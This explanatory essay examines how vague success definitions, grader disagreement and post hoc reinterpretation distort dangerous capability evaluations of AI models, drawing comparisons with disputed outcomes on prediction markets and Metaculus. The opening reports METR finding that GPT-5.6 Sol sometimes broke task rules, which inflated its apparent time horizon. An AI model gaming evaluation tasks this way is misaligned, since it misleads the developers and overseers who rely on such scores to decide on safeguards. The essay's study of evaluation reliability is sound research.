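# Ambiguous resolution criteria as a source of error in dangerous capability evaluations

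## What is a resolution criterion, and where do capability evaluations use one?

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that the longest software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time would take a human about 11 hours. The estimate rises to more than 270 hours if attempts in which the model broke the task's rules are counted as successes instead of failures.

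The rule about those attempts is a resolution criterion, which is a written rule that decides whether a forecast came true, whether a model passed a task, or whether it reached a threshold. The term comes from forecasting, where people put probabilities on future events and somebody later has to declare what happened. The person, panel or system that applies the criterion to the facts is called the resolver. Dangerous capability evaluations depend on both criteria and resolvers to test whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack alone. The result is a number, such as a percentage or a number of hours, that depends on rules people wrote for several of the steps between the model's behaviour and that number. If two careful readers can interpret one of these rules differently, they can get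 different numbers from the same behaviour.

### The safety policies

The results matter because AI companies have tied safeguards to them. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which the developer is supposed to strengthen safeguards against theft of the model, misuse, or misbehaviour by the model itself. Lawmakers have started to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories.

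OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly strengthens existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of route to such harm and needs safeguards while still in development. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

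Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which are not named as a series of levels. They concern help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Older coverage refers to AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3, but Anthropic now uses that label only for the safeguards it maintains on existing models.

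Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear in less capable models.

### From the wording of a threshold to a decision

Getting from a sentence in one of these policies to a decision about a model takes seven steps. They are easier to follow with an invented task, *find and fix the fault in this server within two hours*. The model gets a command line on a machine whose website has stopped responding.

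The company first writes the threshold. The server task might bear on OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which a model reaches when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, approves the risk analysis behind each threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Neither the threshold's wording nor these approvals settle how good "highly performant" is, or whether an assistant counts if it repairs servers well but designs experiments badly.

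A threshold with a number in it can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and the company had to add a footnote explaining what doubling means. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), doubling the rate means two years' growth in one year, which is an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic still revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed a case the earlier wording had left open, in which overall progress holds steady or slows but would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

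Next, an evaluation team at the developer, or an outside tester such as METR, chooses tasks to stand in for the threshold. Repairing servers is part of what a research engineer does, but someone has to judge whether it is a fair sample of the job. The tasks also need what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity, which means that a model can pass the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. If a log file on the server names the broken setting in plain English, a model can pass without diagnosing anything. If the machine lacks a tool that the repair requires, no model can pass. Zhu and colleagues found a problem of the first kind in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. An agent that returned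 nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

The task author then writes the success definition, the rule that turns what the model did into a pass, a fail or a partial score. "Find and fix the fault" is too vague to be such a rule. Suppose a program on the server is slowly using up memory, and the model restarts the machine without finding the cause. The website comes back but will go down again in a few days, so it is unclear whether the model fixed the fault. The model might also restore a backup and wipe out a day of customer orders, finish a minute late because a download was slow, or copy the answer from the author's own notes in a forgotten folder. A thorough author will have ruled on some of these cases in advance but will not have thought of others. These rulings affect outcome validity, the property that a task counts as passed if and only if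 the model in fact did it. Zhu and colleagues cite a well-known failure in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software and checks the repairs with automatic tests. Some wrong repairs pass those tests, often enough that 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard were incorrect.

The evaluation team chooses a program, a human expert or a language model as the grader that applies the definition. A program might request a page from the website and record a pass if the page loads. An engineer would read the record of the model's commands. A language model could score the same record against a rubric, which is a list of points to check. The choice of grader can change the definition in practice. A program that only loads a page cannot distinguish a repair from a restart, even if the written definition does.

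The team also decides how to combine single results into a total score. It chooses whether the model gets one attempt at each server or the best of five, whether half a repair earns half a point, and whether a crash of the test machine counts as a failure or the run is thrown away. OpenAI says it tests with the most capable settings available and with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It treats the result as a lower bound because people outside the company may later find ways to get better performance from the model.

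The developer then compares the total with an indicative threshold, a test score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. For the server tasks, this might be 50 repairs out of 100. OpenAI sets these scores in advance for its automated tests. Google's "alert thresholds" can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, Google's response can include updating the alert threshold.

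In October 2024, Anthropic stopped basing its decisions on prespecified tests. It argued that such tests can miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a serious argument, and it means some of the vagueness in these policies is deliberate. But it also leaves outsiders with less to check a decision against. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it writes that one developer's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

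In the last step, people decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the test results and can conclude that the model has crossed it, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the score informs the group's conclusion but does not determine it. The group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the officer's duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

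OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra shows why this step can matter. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, based on test results and expert assessments. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Being unable to rule out a capability is a weaker standard of proof than finding that the model has it, so a committee that acts on the weaker standard will trigger safeguards earlier on the same evidence.

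### Three faults, and the error that a confidence interval covers

Suppose the test has 100 broken servers and the model gets 55 websites running again. In 20 of those cases, it only restarted the machine.

If the success definition is vague about restarts, the score could be either 55 or 35. A program that only loads a page will still give 55 every time it runs, and nobody looking at the output would guess that the definition also allowed 35.

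Graders can also disagree while applying the same definition, even a clear one. Say the author has now added that the model must identify the leaking program before it restarts anything. The model does so in a single line, in the middle of a record thousands of lines long. One engineer passes the model, but another fails it because he missed that line. A loose rule gives graders more to disagree about, so the two faults often occur together. They still need separate treatment, because rewriting the rule wouldn't help the engineer who missed the line.

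Post hoc reinterpretation is deciding what a criterion means after seeing the result it applies to. For example, a committee sees a score of 55 against an indicative threshold of 50, goes back to the records, and decides that restarts should never have counted. The score drops to 35, below the threshold. The new reading may well be the better one, but the committee looked for it only because of the result. Had the model scored 45, nobody would have had the same reason to look for repairs that the grader had wrongly failed, so corrections will tend to lower scores even if everyone is honest. The committee can also reinterpret the wording of the capability threshold in this way.

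Sampling error, by contrast, arises because the team tested only a sample of 100 servers, and another 100 would have given a slightly different score. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 55 passes out of 100, it runs from about 45% to 65%, and with 35 passes, from about 26% to 44%. The two intervals don't overlap, even though both describe the same model taking the same actions on the same servers.

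More testing doesn't close the gap between the two scores either. With 1,000 servers and the same behaviour, the intervals shrink to about 52–58% and 32–38%, but the 20-point gap remains. Similarly, a lenient grader raises the centre of the interval, because the interval estimates the score that this grader would award over many such servers. In METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval under the strict rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, far below 270 hours.

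The error is hidden because a reader who gets one score and one interval sees what looks like a complete margin of error. The reader cannot tell from it that another reading of the rule, another grader or an earlier decision about restarts would have changed the score. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, and METR printed its conflicting figures side by side. The ordinary interval is computed from one set of passes and fails, so it leaves out disagreement between graders. An analyst can widen it to include that disagreement if several graders score the same attempts.

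### What forecasting questions can and cannot show

Like capability evaluations, forecasting platforms have to turn a vague matter into a yes or a no, and their failures are easier to study because they do it in public. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast future events, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It prefers to ask what score the country will get in a future edition of the *Freedom in the World* report. A country's score in a report is not the same as its collapse, just as repairing servers is not the same as being a good research engineer, but readers should be able to agree on the question about the score both before and after the event.

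Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to a scoring method when they take part, and if two of them read the text differently but reasonably, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Only the platform's administrators can resolve a question. When they cannot do so fairly, they can annul it, which closes the question without an outcome so that no forecast on it counts. Capability evaluations have no settled equivalent of annulment. METR came close when it declined to call any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but it still needed a view on the model, which it based on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI.

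Success definitions in capability evaluations differ from forecasting questions in when they can be changed and how public they are. A forecasting question is public before the event, and forecasters' scores depend on its wording, so administrators hesitate to alter it once it is open. A success definition is usually written before the test too, but its author can revise it after reading what the model did, and often should, because models find solutions that nobody foresaw. Developers also have good reason to keep some tasks private, because a published biology test could serve as a guide to dangerous questions, and published answers can end up in the next model's training data.

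The larger difference between forecasting questions and capability evaluations is probably that forecasters have opponents, who stand to lose from a bad resolution and so have a reason to read the criteria closely. Metaculus asks users to report ambiguities while a question is open, and demands stronger evidence from those who first complain after the question has closed. An AI developer writes its own thresholds, typically runs many of the tests and makes the final decision, and no opponent loses points if it reads the criteria generously. Outside testers only partly fill the opponent's role. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff approval over the published account. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal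 oversight. Anthropic has promised outside review of heavily redacted reports on models that cross its automated-research threshold, and says the reviewer's disagreements will be made public. Anthropic will choose the reviewers, subject to the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

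## How do forecasting platforms end up with disputed outcomes?

Forecasting platforms have tried several ways of deciding how a question resolves. Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff, and Manifold leaves it to whoever wrote the question. Polymarket puts disputed cases to a vote among the owners of a cryptocurrency, while Kalshi decides for itself under a rulebook it files with an American regulator. None of these arrangements has ended arguments over what a question meant.

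### Who decides

Metaculus administrators follow the written criteria wherever they can and ignore the background text that accompanies a question. Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished two ways of closing a question without an outcome. It uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Forecasters get no score in either case. If a source named in the criteria becomes defunct, the administrators look for a functional equivalent. They can also reverse a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time.

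On Manifold, where people bet play money, the author of a question normally resolves it. The author knows what they wanted to find out, but other bettors have to guess how the author will interpret the question. One commenter on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, thought most Manifold markets were probably too imprecise. Manifold usually cancels ambiguous markets.

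Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure. Traders buy tokens that pay $1 if the trader is right and nothing otherwise. When an event is over, somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody objects, the market closes about two hours later. Anyone who objects has to match the bond, which Polymarket says is typically $750, and the objection leads to a new proposal. If somebody objects to that as well, the question goes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They argue on the chat service Discord for a day or two, then vote for about 48 hours, with one vote per UMA token staked.

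Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, reported for Barron's that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. The penalty is meant to discourage dishonest votes, but it also discourages voting against the expected majority, because a voter profits by guessing how the others will vote.

In August 2025, UMA moved to accept proposed outcomes only from approved addresses, although Polymarket's *Resolution* says anyone can propose one. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that the first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Polymarket can also publish "Additional context" on a market's rules after trading has begun, and it once refunded traders because it thought UMA's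 voters had got the answer wrong. Its newer platform for Americans doesn't use UMA.

Kalshi's procedure is simpler. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract names a rule and a source, and the company applies the rule to what the source reports, usually within hours. Kalshi's contract terms also let it open a review "at its sole discretion". A committee of the company's board can then make a binding decision, and DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* found no independent appeal. If Kalshi considers an outcome unresolvable, it can settle the contract at the last traded price.

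### The "permanent" peace deal

In June 2026, a disagreement about the word "permanent" left a group of Polymarket markets unsettled after $345 million in trades (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Traders had bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various deadlines, including June 15. The rules excluded temporary agreements and required a deal to indicate explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them.

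On June 14, President Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum contained commitments to end military operations immediately and permanently and to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

Traders who had bet Yes relied on the word "permanent" in the memorandum and on the two governments' statements. They could also cite the "or" in the rule, since a document that stops the fighting at once arguably shows that hostilities "have ended", whatever happens on day 61. Traders who had bet No replied that a deal to negotiate a final deal is by definition interim, and that Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions were still unsettled. On June 17, with voting under way, Trump gave the No side another argument when he told reporters, "If I don't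 like it, we'll go back to shooting at them", as quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

The No side also disputed the date. According to Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*, the June 15 market required an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments. The No side said nobody signed anything until June 17, when Trump appeared to sign beside the French president. This seems the weaker of their two objections, because the rule accepted public confirmation in place of a signature.

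The vote went to Yes. By then, trading volume had reached $479 million, $177 million of it on the June 15 deadline. Volume counts every sale of the same token, so it overstates how much money passed from losers to winners at the end. One trader, who lost 100,000 shekels, told Calcalist he could have sold earlier at an 80% loss but held on because he was sure a permanent agreement was impossible. He may have been right about the diplomacy, since attacks had resumed by the time Calcalist wrote.

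Traders who lost money blamed the voters. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reported that 565 people took part in the dispute and that at least three wallets had both bet on Yes and voted for it. Omer Agniyahu, a trader who had lost about $2,300, calculated that the seven largest holders cast 50.3% of the votes, all for Yes. But more than 99% of the voting power was already behind Yes on June 17, so Yes would probably have won even if those seven had held less than half the votes. That 99% can't be treated as hundreds of independent readings of the rule, because anyone who could see which way the vote was going stood to lose tokens by disagreeing.

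### The bitcoin sale and the phone call

Earlier the same month, UMA holders had ruled on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* put the trades at $85 million. After the deadline, Strategy disclosed in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold some bitcoin. Traders on the Yes side argued that the sale took place before May 31 and that the market was about when the sale happened, not when it was disclosed. The opposing argument was that the answer was No because nothing made public by the deadline showed a sale. The market resolved No.

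Either rule can work, but traders need to know which one applies. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* records another disputed market in which Polymarket announced, an hour before voting began, that information published after the deadline could still count. Metaculus's general rule for questions about when something will happen is to use the date the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence arrives later. The Strategy ruling resembles a failure of outcome validity in a capability evaluation, where a model does the task but the grader records a fail because the evidence was in the wrong place.

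A smaller Polymarket dispute, over about $12 million, was about whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, he answered, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report the two men's calls, never confirmed one. On March 29, a UMA voter with roughly a tenth of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the market's odds of a conversation rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news about a call. Traders were by then forecasting how the vote would go. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No.

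### An AI question that Metaculus annulled

In the Metaculus question *When will an AI program be better than humans*, 185 people estimated when an AI program would overtake humans at making Metaculus forecasts. Their combined estimate was August 2032. Metaculus annulled the question, so none of them got a score for it.

The title is ambiguous, whether or not that was the reason. "Humans" could mean the average user, the site's combined forecast or a team of professionals, and "an AI program" could mean a single model or a system that averages dozens of them. Other questions on the site name the opponent. Forecasters there gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. They expected language models to beat superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench in February 2028. The choice of opponent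 could easily account for part of the gap between 2028 and 2032, though the estimates may date from different times.

### Where the disputes come from

Outcomes are disputed when a question uses terms that nobody defined tightly enough, such as "permanent" or "better than humans". The most famous case is "suit". In 2025, traders put over $200 million into a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July, and the rules didn't define the word. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the disagreement after he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called the outfit a suit, while others said it had no tie or wasn't a matching set. Traders challenged both Yes and No as outcomes before a vote settled on No.

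Outcomes can also be disputed when the source meant to settle the question stops publishing or contradicts another source. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (aphyer, 2024) describes a Polymarket market on Venezuela's presidential election whose primary source was official information. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders then had to work out whether "official information" outranked a consensus of credible reporting. More than $6 million had gone into such contracts, according to *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z crypto.

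Some events don't fit any of the outcomes a market offers. In the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes. In February 2026, a death interrupted one of Kalshi's markets on Iran after about $21.7 million in trades. Kalshi settled the market at the last price before the death, citing an exception already in the market's rules. Within days it moved to add that rule to its general rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

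Metaculus openly accepts that even well-made questions can't cover every outcome. A Kalshi spokesperson, however, told Barron's that the company's contracts contain provisions for every possible scenario. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), which amended contracts the company had already certified.

More detail can create a different problem, a conflict between a question's wording and its intent. Read literally, "Will a nuclear detonation occur in a Japanese city by 2030?" was already answered by the bombings of 1945. Metaculus uses this as a hypothetical case in which common sense should prevail. The commenter who complained about Manifold's imprecision also argued that the more precisely an author defines the criteria, the more likely they are to diverge from the headline question, which is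 the one people want answered. The example was a Kalshi market headed "Will student loan debt be forgiven?", where the rules were clear but, in the commenter's view, did not match the headline. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* also warns that markets with nearly identical titles can have materially different criteria.

Finally, the resolver may have bet on the result. Barron's randomly sampled 50 Polymarket markets that UMA holders had decided over four months and found voters with active bets in 36 of them (72%). In every case, those voters voted the way they had bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found a voter with a direct stake in about one dispute in five. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and found that the ten largest wallets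 held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. Chance in a sample of 50 can't explain the gap between 72% and 20%, so the two newspapers probably counted different things or looked at different periods.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone changed an outcome. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question made no difference to the results. One voter, removed from a UMA group over allegations of market manipulation, defended voting on his own bets by saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". His argument has some basis, since the people who know a market's rules best have often traded in it.

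Wen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for Lambur's position. They asked language models to resolve 259 disputed markets, using web access limited to information from before each vote. The best model agreed with UMA's ruling in 232. If self-interested voters were regularly overturning obvious answers, a model with no stake in the outcome should disagree more often. Still, some of the 27 rulings it disagreed with could be wrong, and a model that reads the same public arguments as the voters could repeat their mistakes.

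UMA's protection against someone buying control of a vote looks thin. Its designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a result would cost more than anyone could gain, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In May 2026, all the tokens in circulation were worth roughly $46 million. A month later, traders exchanged $177 million on a single deadline of the Iran market. A buyer would drive up the token's price, and trading volume overstates the possible winnings, but the safety margin still looks small.

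Disputes may be hard to predict from the wording of a question's rules. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules and timestamps of 1,098 events, half of which had ended in dispute, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that clear wording is not decisive and that disputes mostly come from outside developments, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation.

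The experiment doesn't quite support that. A model's failure to spot bad wording doesn't prove that the wording was good, and two of the four models did worse than chance. A better explanation may be that ambiguity depends on the event as well as the text. For example, the word "suit" is usually clear enough, but it becomes ambiguous when a president wears something close to a suit.

### How common disputes are

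Disputes are rare, though the available counts differ in what they include. Wen and colleagues found that 558 of the 140,582 events on Polymarket by October 2025 had been disputed, or about 0.4%. Polymarket told Barron's in May 2026 that 0.21% of its markets over the previous 12 months had gone to a UMA vote. That figure is lower partly because a market needs two objections before it reaches a vote. Across UMA as a whole, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed.

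The number of disputes on Polymarket is rising. UMA holders voted on 354 Polymarket markets in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. By mid-May, more than 1,150 markets had been disputed that year, exceeding the total for 2025. But Polymarket has also grown a lot, so the share of markets that are disputed may not have risen. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) collected 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026.

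Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputed events that Wen and colleagues found, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. The high share for sports is surprising, since a match usually has a clear winner. But these shares don't show which subject is most prone to disputes, because they don't account for the number of markets in each category.

Counting markets also gives a market on a football match the same weight as one on a peace treaty. Trading in the disputed events came to $972 million, and the suit market alone would make up more than a fifth of that. The Iran markets later drew about half as much again. A Polymarket market picked at random is almost never disputed, but disputes are much more common among the big political questions.

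### Is one dispute in 20 tolerable?

In a debate in the LessWrong comments under *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, one reader thought it would be fine if about 5% of markets ended in dispute. That figure was hypothetical, and another participant estimated Polymarket's rate at 0.3% to 1%. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact number.

The reader argued that traders can price in the risk of an ambiguous resolution. If nobody can tell which way an ambiguous market will go, a person with positions in 10,000 markets will see about 500 resolve strangely, win some and lose others, and come out roughly even. The cost is a wider gap between buying and selling prices, perhaps five percentage points. The reader also thought that most everyday deals carry about a 5% risk that the other side fails to deliver, and cited Uber drivers who don't turn up.

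The opponents imagined a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. People could still trade it, but they could no longer infer much about Google from a fall in the price. The opponents added that ambiguity ruins arbitrage, which helps keep prices accurate. A trader who buys a contract at 70% on one platform and sells the same contract at 80% on another can't count on the profit if the platforms might resolve it differently. If one platform cancels the contract as ambiguous, the trader still holds the bet on the other. On reliability in ordinary life, one opponent found that the average customer of a Californian electricity company with a poor reputation had gone without power for 0.05% of the year.

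Disputes over how prediction markets resolve cluster around contested elections and wars, where a trusted answer would be most useful. Markets resolve cleanly when everyone already agrees on what happened, and in those cases nobody needs a market to settle the question.

The opponents have the stronger argument, at least for anyone who wants an answer to a particular question and isn't running a portfolio. Averaging over 10,000 markets doesn't help a company decide whether one model has crossed one threshold. It's also doubtful that the errors are random, and errors biased in one direction don't cancel out across many markets. The Strategy and Trump–Xi markets both resolved No because proof was missing or late, and Metaculus warns that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No.

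Questions about AI may be much more ambiguous than average. In 2024, one participant guessed that a third of those on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift a forecast by more than 10%. The same person said that most questions about AI benchmarks didn't specify whether the model could search the web or take a majority vote over several attempts. These are one person's impressions, but evaluators have to settle the same details when they decide how to run and score a test.

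### A panel of experts for AI questions

The forecasting project Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council for questions that better wording alone couldn't fix. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them for a verdict.

One forecasting project's founders gave the example of someone in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 a program will be able to teach itself superhuman Othello by playing against itself. The techniques behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go that way, very plausibly make this true. But if nobody builds the Othello program, the forecast is false if read literally. The founders proposed asking experts whether such a program could have been built with the technology and resources of the time. Many capability thresholds raise the same problem, because they concern what a model could do for someone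 who tried.

Experts could also judge whether results on two versions of a computer game were comparable, or what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge" in a program that supposedly learned everything for itself. When no measurable event would do, experts could report how promising a line of research looked to them, and forecasters could predict that opinion.

The council started as a trial, with plans for more members and a public database of verdicts. Its later history is unclear, and it doesn't seem to have become a standard resolver for AI questions. Metaculus uses a similar arrangement, called a Resolution Council, for questions it thinks could be in the site's top 1% for impact. The criteria name the person or group who will decide, so forecasters know from the start whose judgement they are predicting. If a member isn't available when the question resolves, Metaculus may choose a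 replacement.

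## How much can a disputed outcome change a forecasting score?

A platform scores forecasters by comparing their probabilities with the outcome the resolver declared. If that outcome is wrong, the score is wrong too, by an amount that depends on the forecast, the number of questions and the scoring rule.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 after a Yes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 after a No. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* suggests as a benchmark for other scores.

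The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the declared outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores below 0. A 90% forecast scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 after a Yes and ln 0.1 = −2.303 after a No, while a 50% forecast scores −0.693 after either. All of Metaculus's scores derive from this rule. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100.

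Both rules are proper, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they put on the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80 on average, but one who gives the honest answer of 17% scores only 0.72.

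### One wrong ruling in 50

Suppose a forecaster says 90% on a question that should resolve Yes, but the resolver declares No. The Brier score on that question rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Over 50 questions, this raises the average Brier score by 0.80 / 50 = 0.016. The log score on the question falls by 2.197, which lowers the average by 0.044, or 4.4 points on Metaculus's scale.

The two changes are in different units, but dividing each by the score of someone who always says 50% makes them comparable. At 90%, they are almost equal. They differ more when the forecaster is more confident, because a reversal worsens the Brier score by 2*p* − 1, which can never exceed 1, and the log score by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper limit.

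| Forecast | Change in average Brier score over 50 questions | As a share of the 50% guesser's score | Change in average log score over 50 questions | As a share of the 50% guesser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004 | 1.6% | 0.008 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.016 | 6.4% | 0.044 | 6.3% |
| 99% | 0.020 | 7.8% | 0.092 | 13.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.020 | 8.0% | 0.138 | 19.9% |

Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the last row shows the worst case on that platform. One bad ruling in 50 questions can then worsen a forecaster's average score by a fifth of the gap between a perfect score and the score from forecasting 50% on every question.

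AI forecasting often uses small sets of questions. Metaculus analysed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 for its users' combined forecast. Critics had called the forecasts near chance, citing a score of 0.237 from a subset of the questions. The score for the full set is better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% on every question. But if four of the questions (about 6%) had been resolved incorrectly, and the forecast had given 90% to the recorded outcome on each, correcting them would raise the average to 0.257. This case is pessimistic because all four errors would have to favour the forecasters, but it is not absurd.

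A reversal affects a comparison between two forecasters less, because both receive the same ruling. If one says *p* and the other says *q*, a reversal changes the gap between their Brier scores on that question by 2(*p* − *q*). If both said 90%, the gap doesn't change. If they said 90% and 70%, one reversal changes their average gap over 50 questions by 0.008.

### The best forecast is a forecast of the ruling

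Forecasters who know that the resolver makes mistakes should allow for them. Suppose an event is 90% likely and the resolver misreads either outcome 10% of the time. The question resolves Yes if the event happens and the resolver reads it correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the event doesn't happen and the resolver misreads that (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The chance of a Yes is therefore 82%, and under a proper scoring rule a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 82%.

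A forecaster who sticks to 90% loses an average of 0.0064 per question under the Brier score and 2.9 points on Metaculus's logarithmic scale, even if they understand the event better than anyone else on the platform. With this resolver, the best forecast is never above 90%, however certain the event is.

Resolution errors that lean one way shift the best forecast in that direction. If the resolver misses 10% of the events that happened but never invents one, the best forecast for an event with a 50% chance is 45%. If errors were equally likely in both directions, it would stay at 50%. Readers who take the published number as the probability of the event will then consistently underestimate it. Traders betting real money made this kind of adjustment for the resolver when they pushed up the odds of a Trump–Xi phone call after one UMA voter announced a vote.

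### What annulment does to a track record

Annulment looks like the safe choice, since nobody gains or loses. It still changes the average if the annulled questions differ from the rest.

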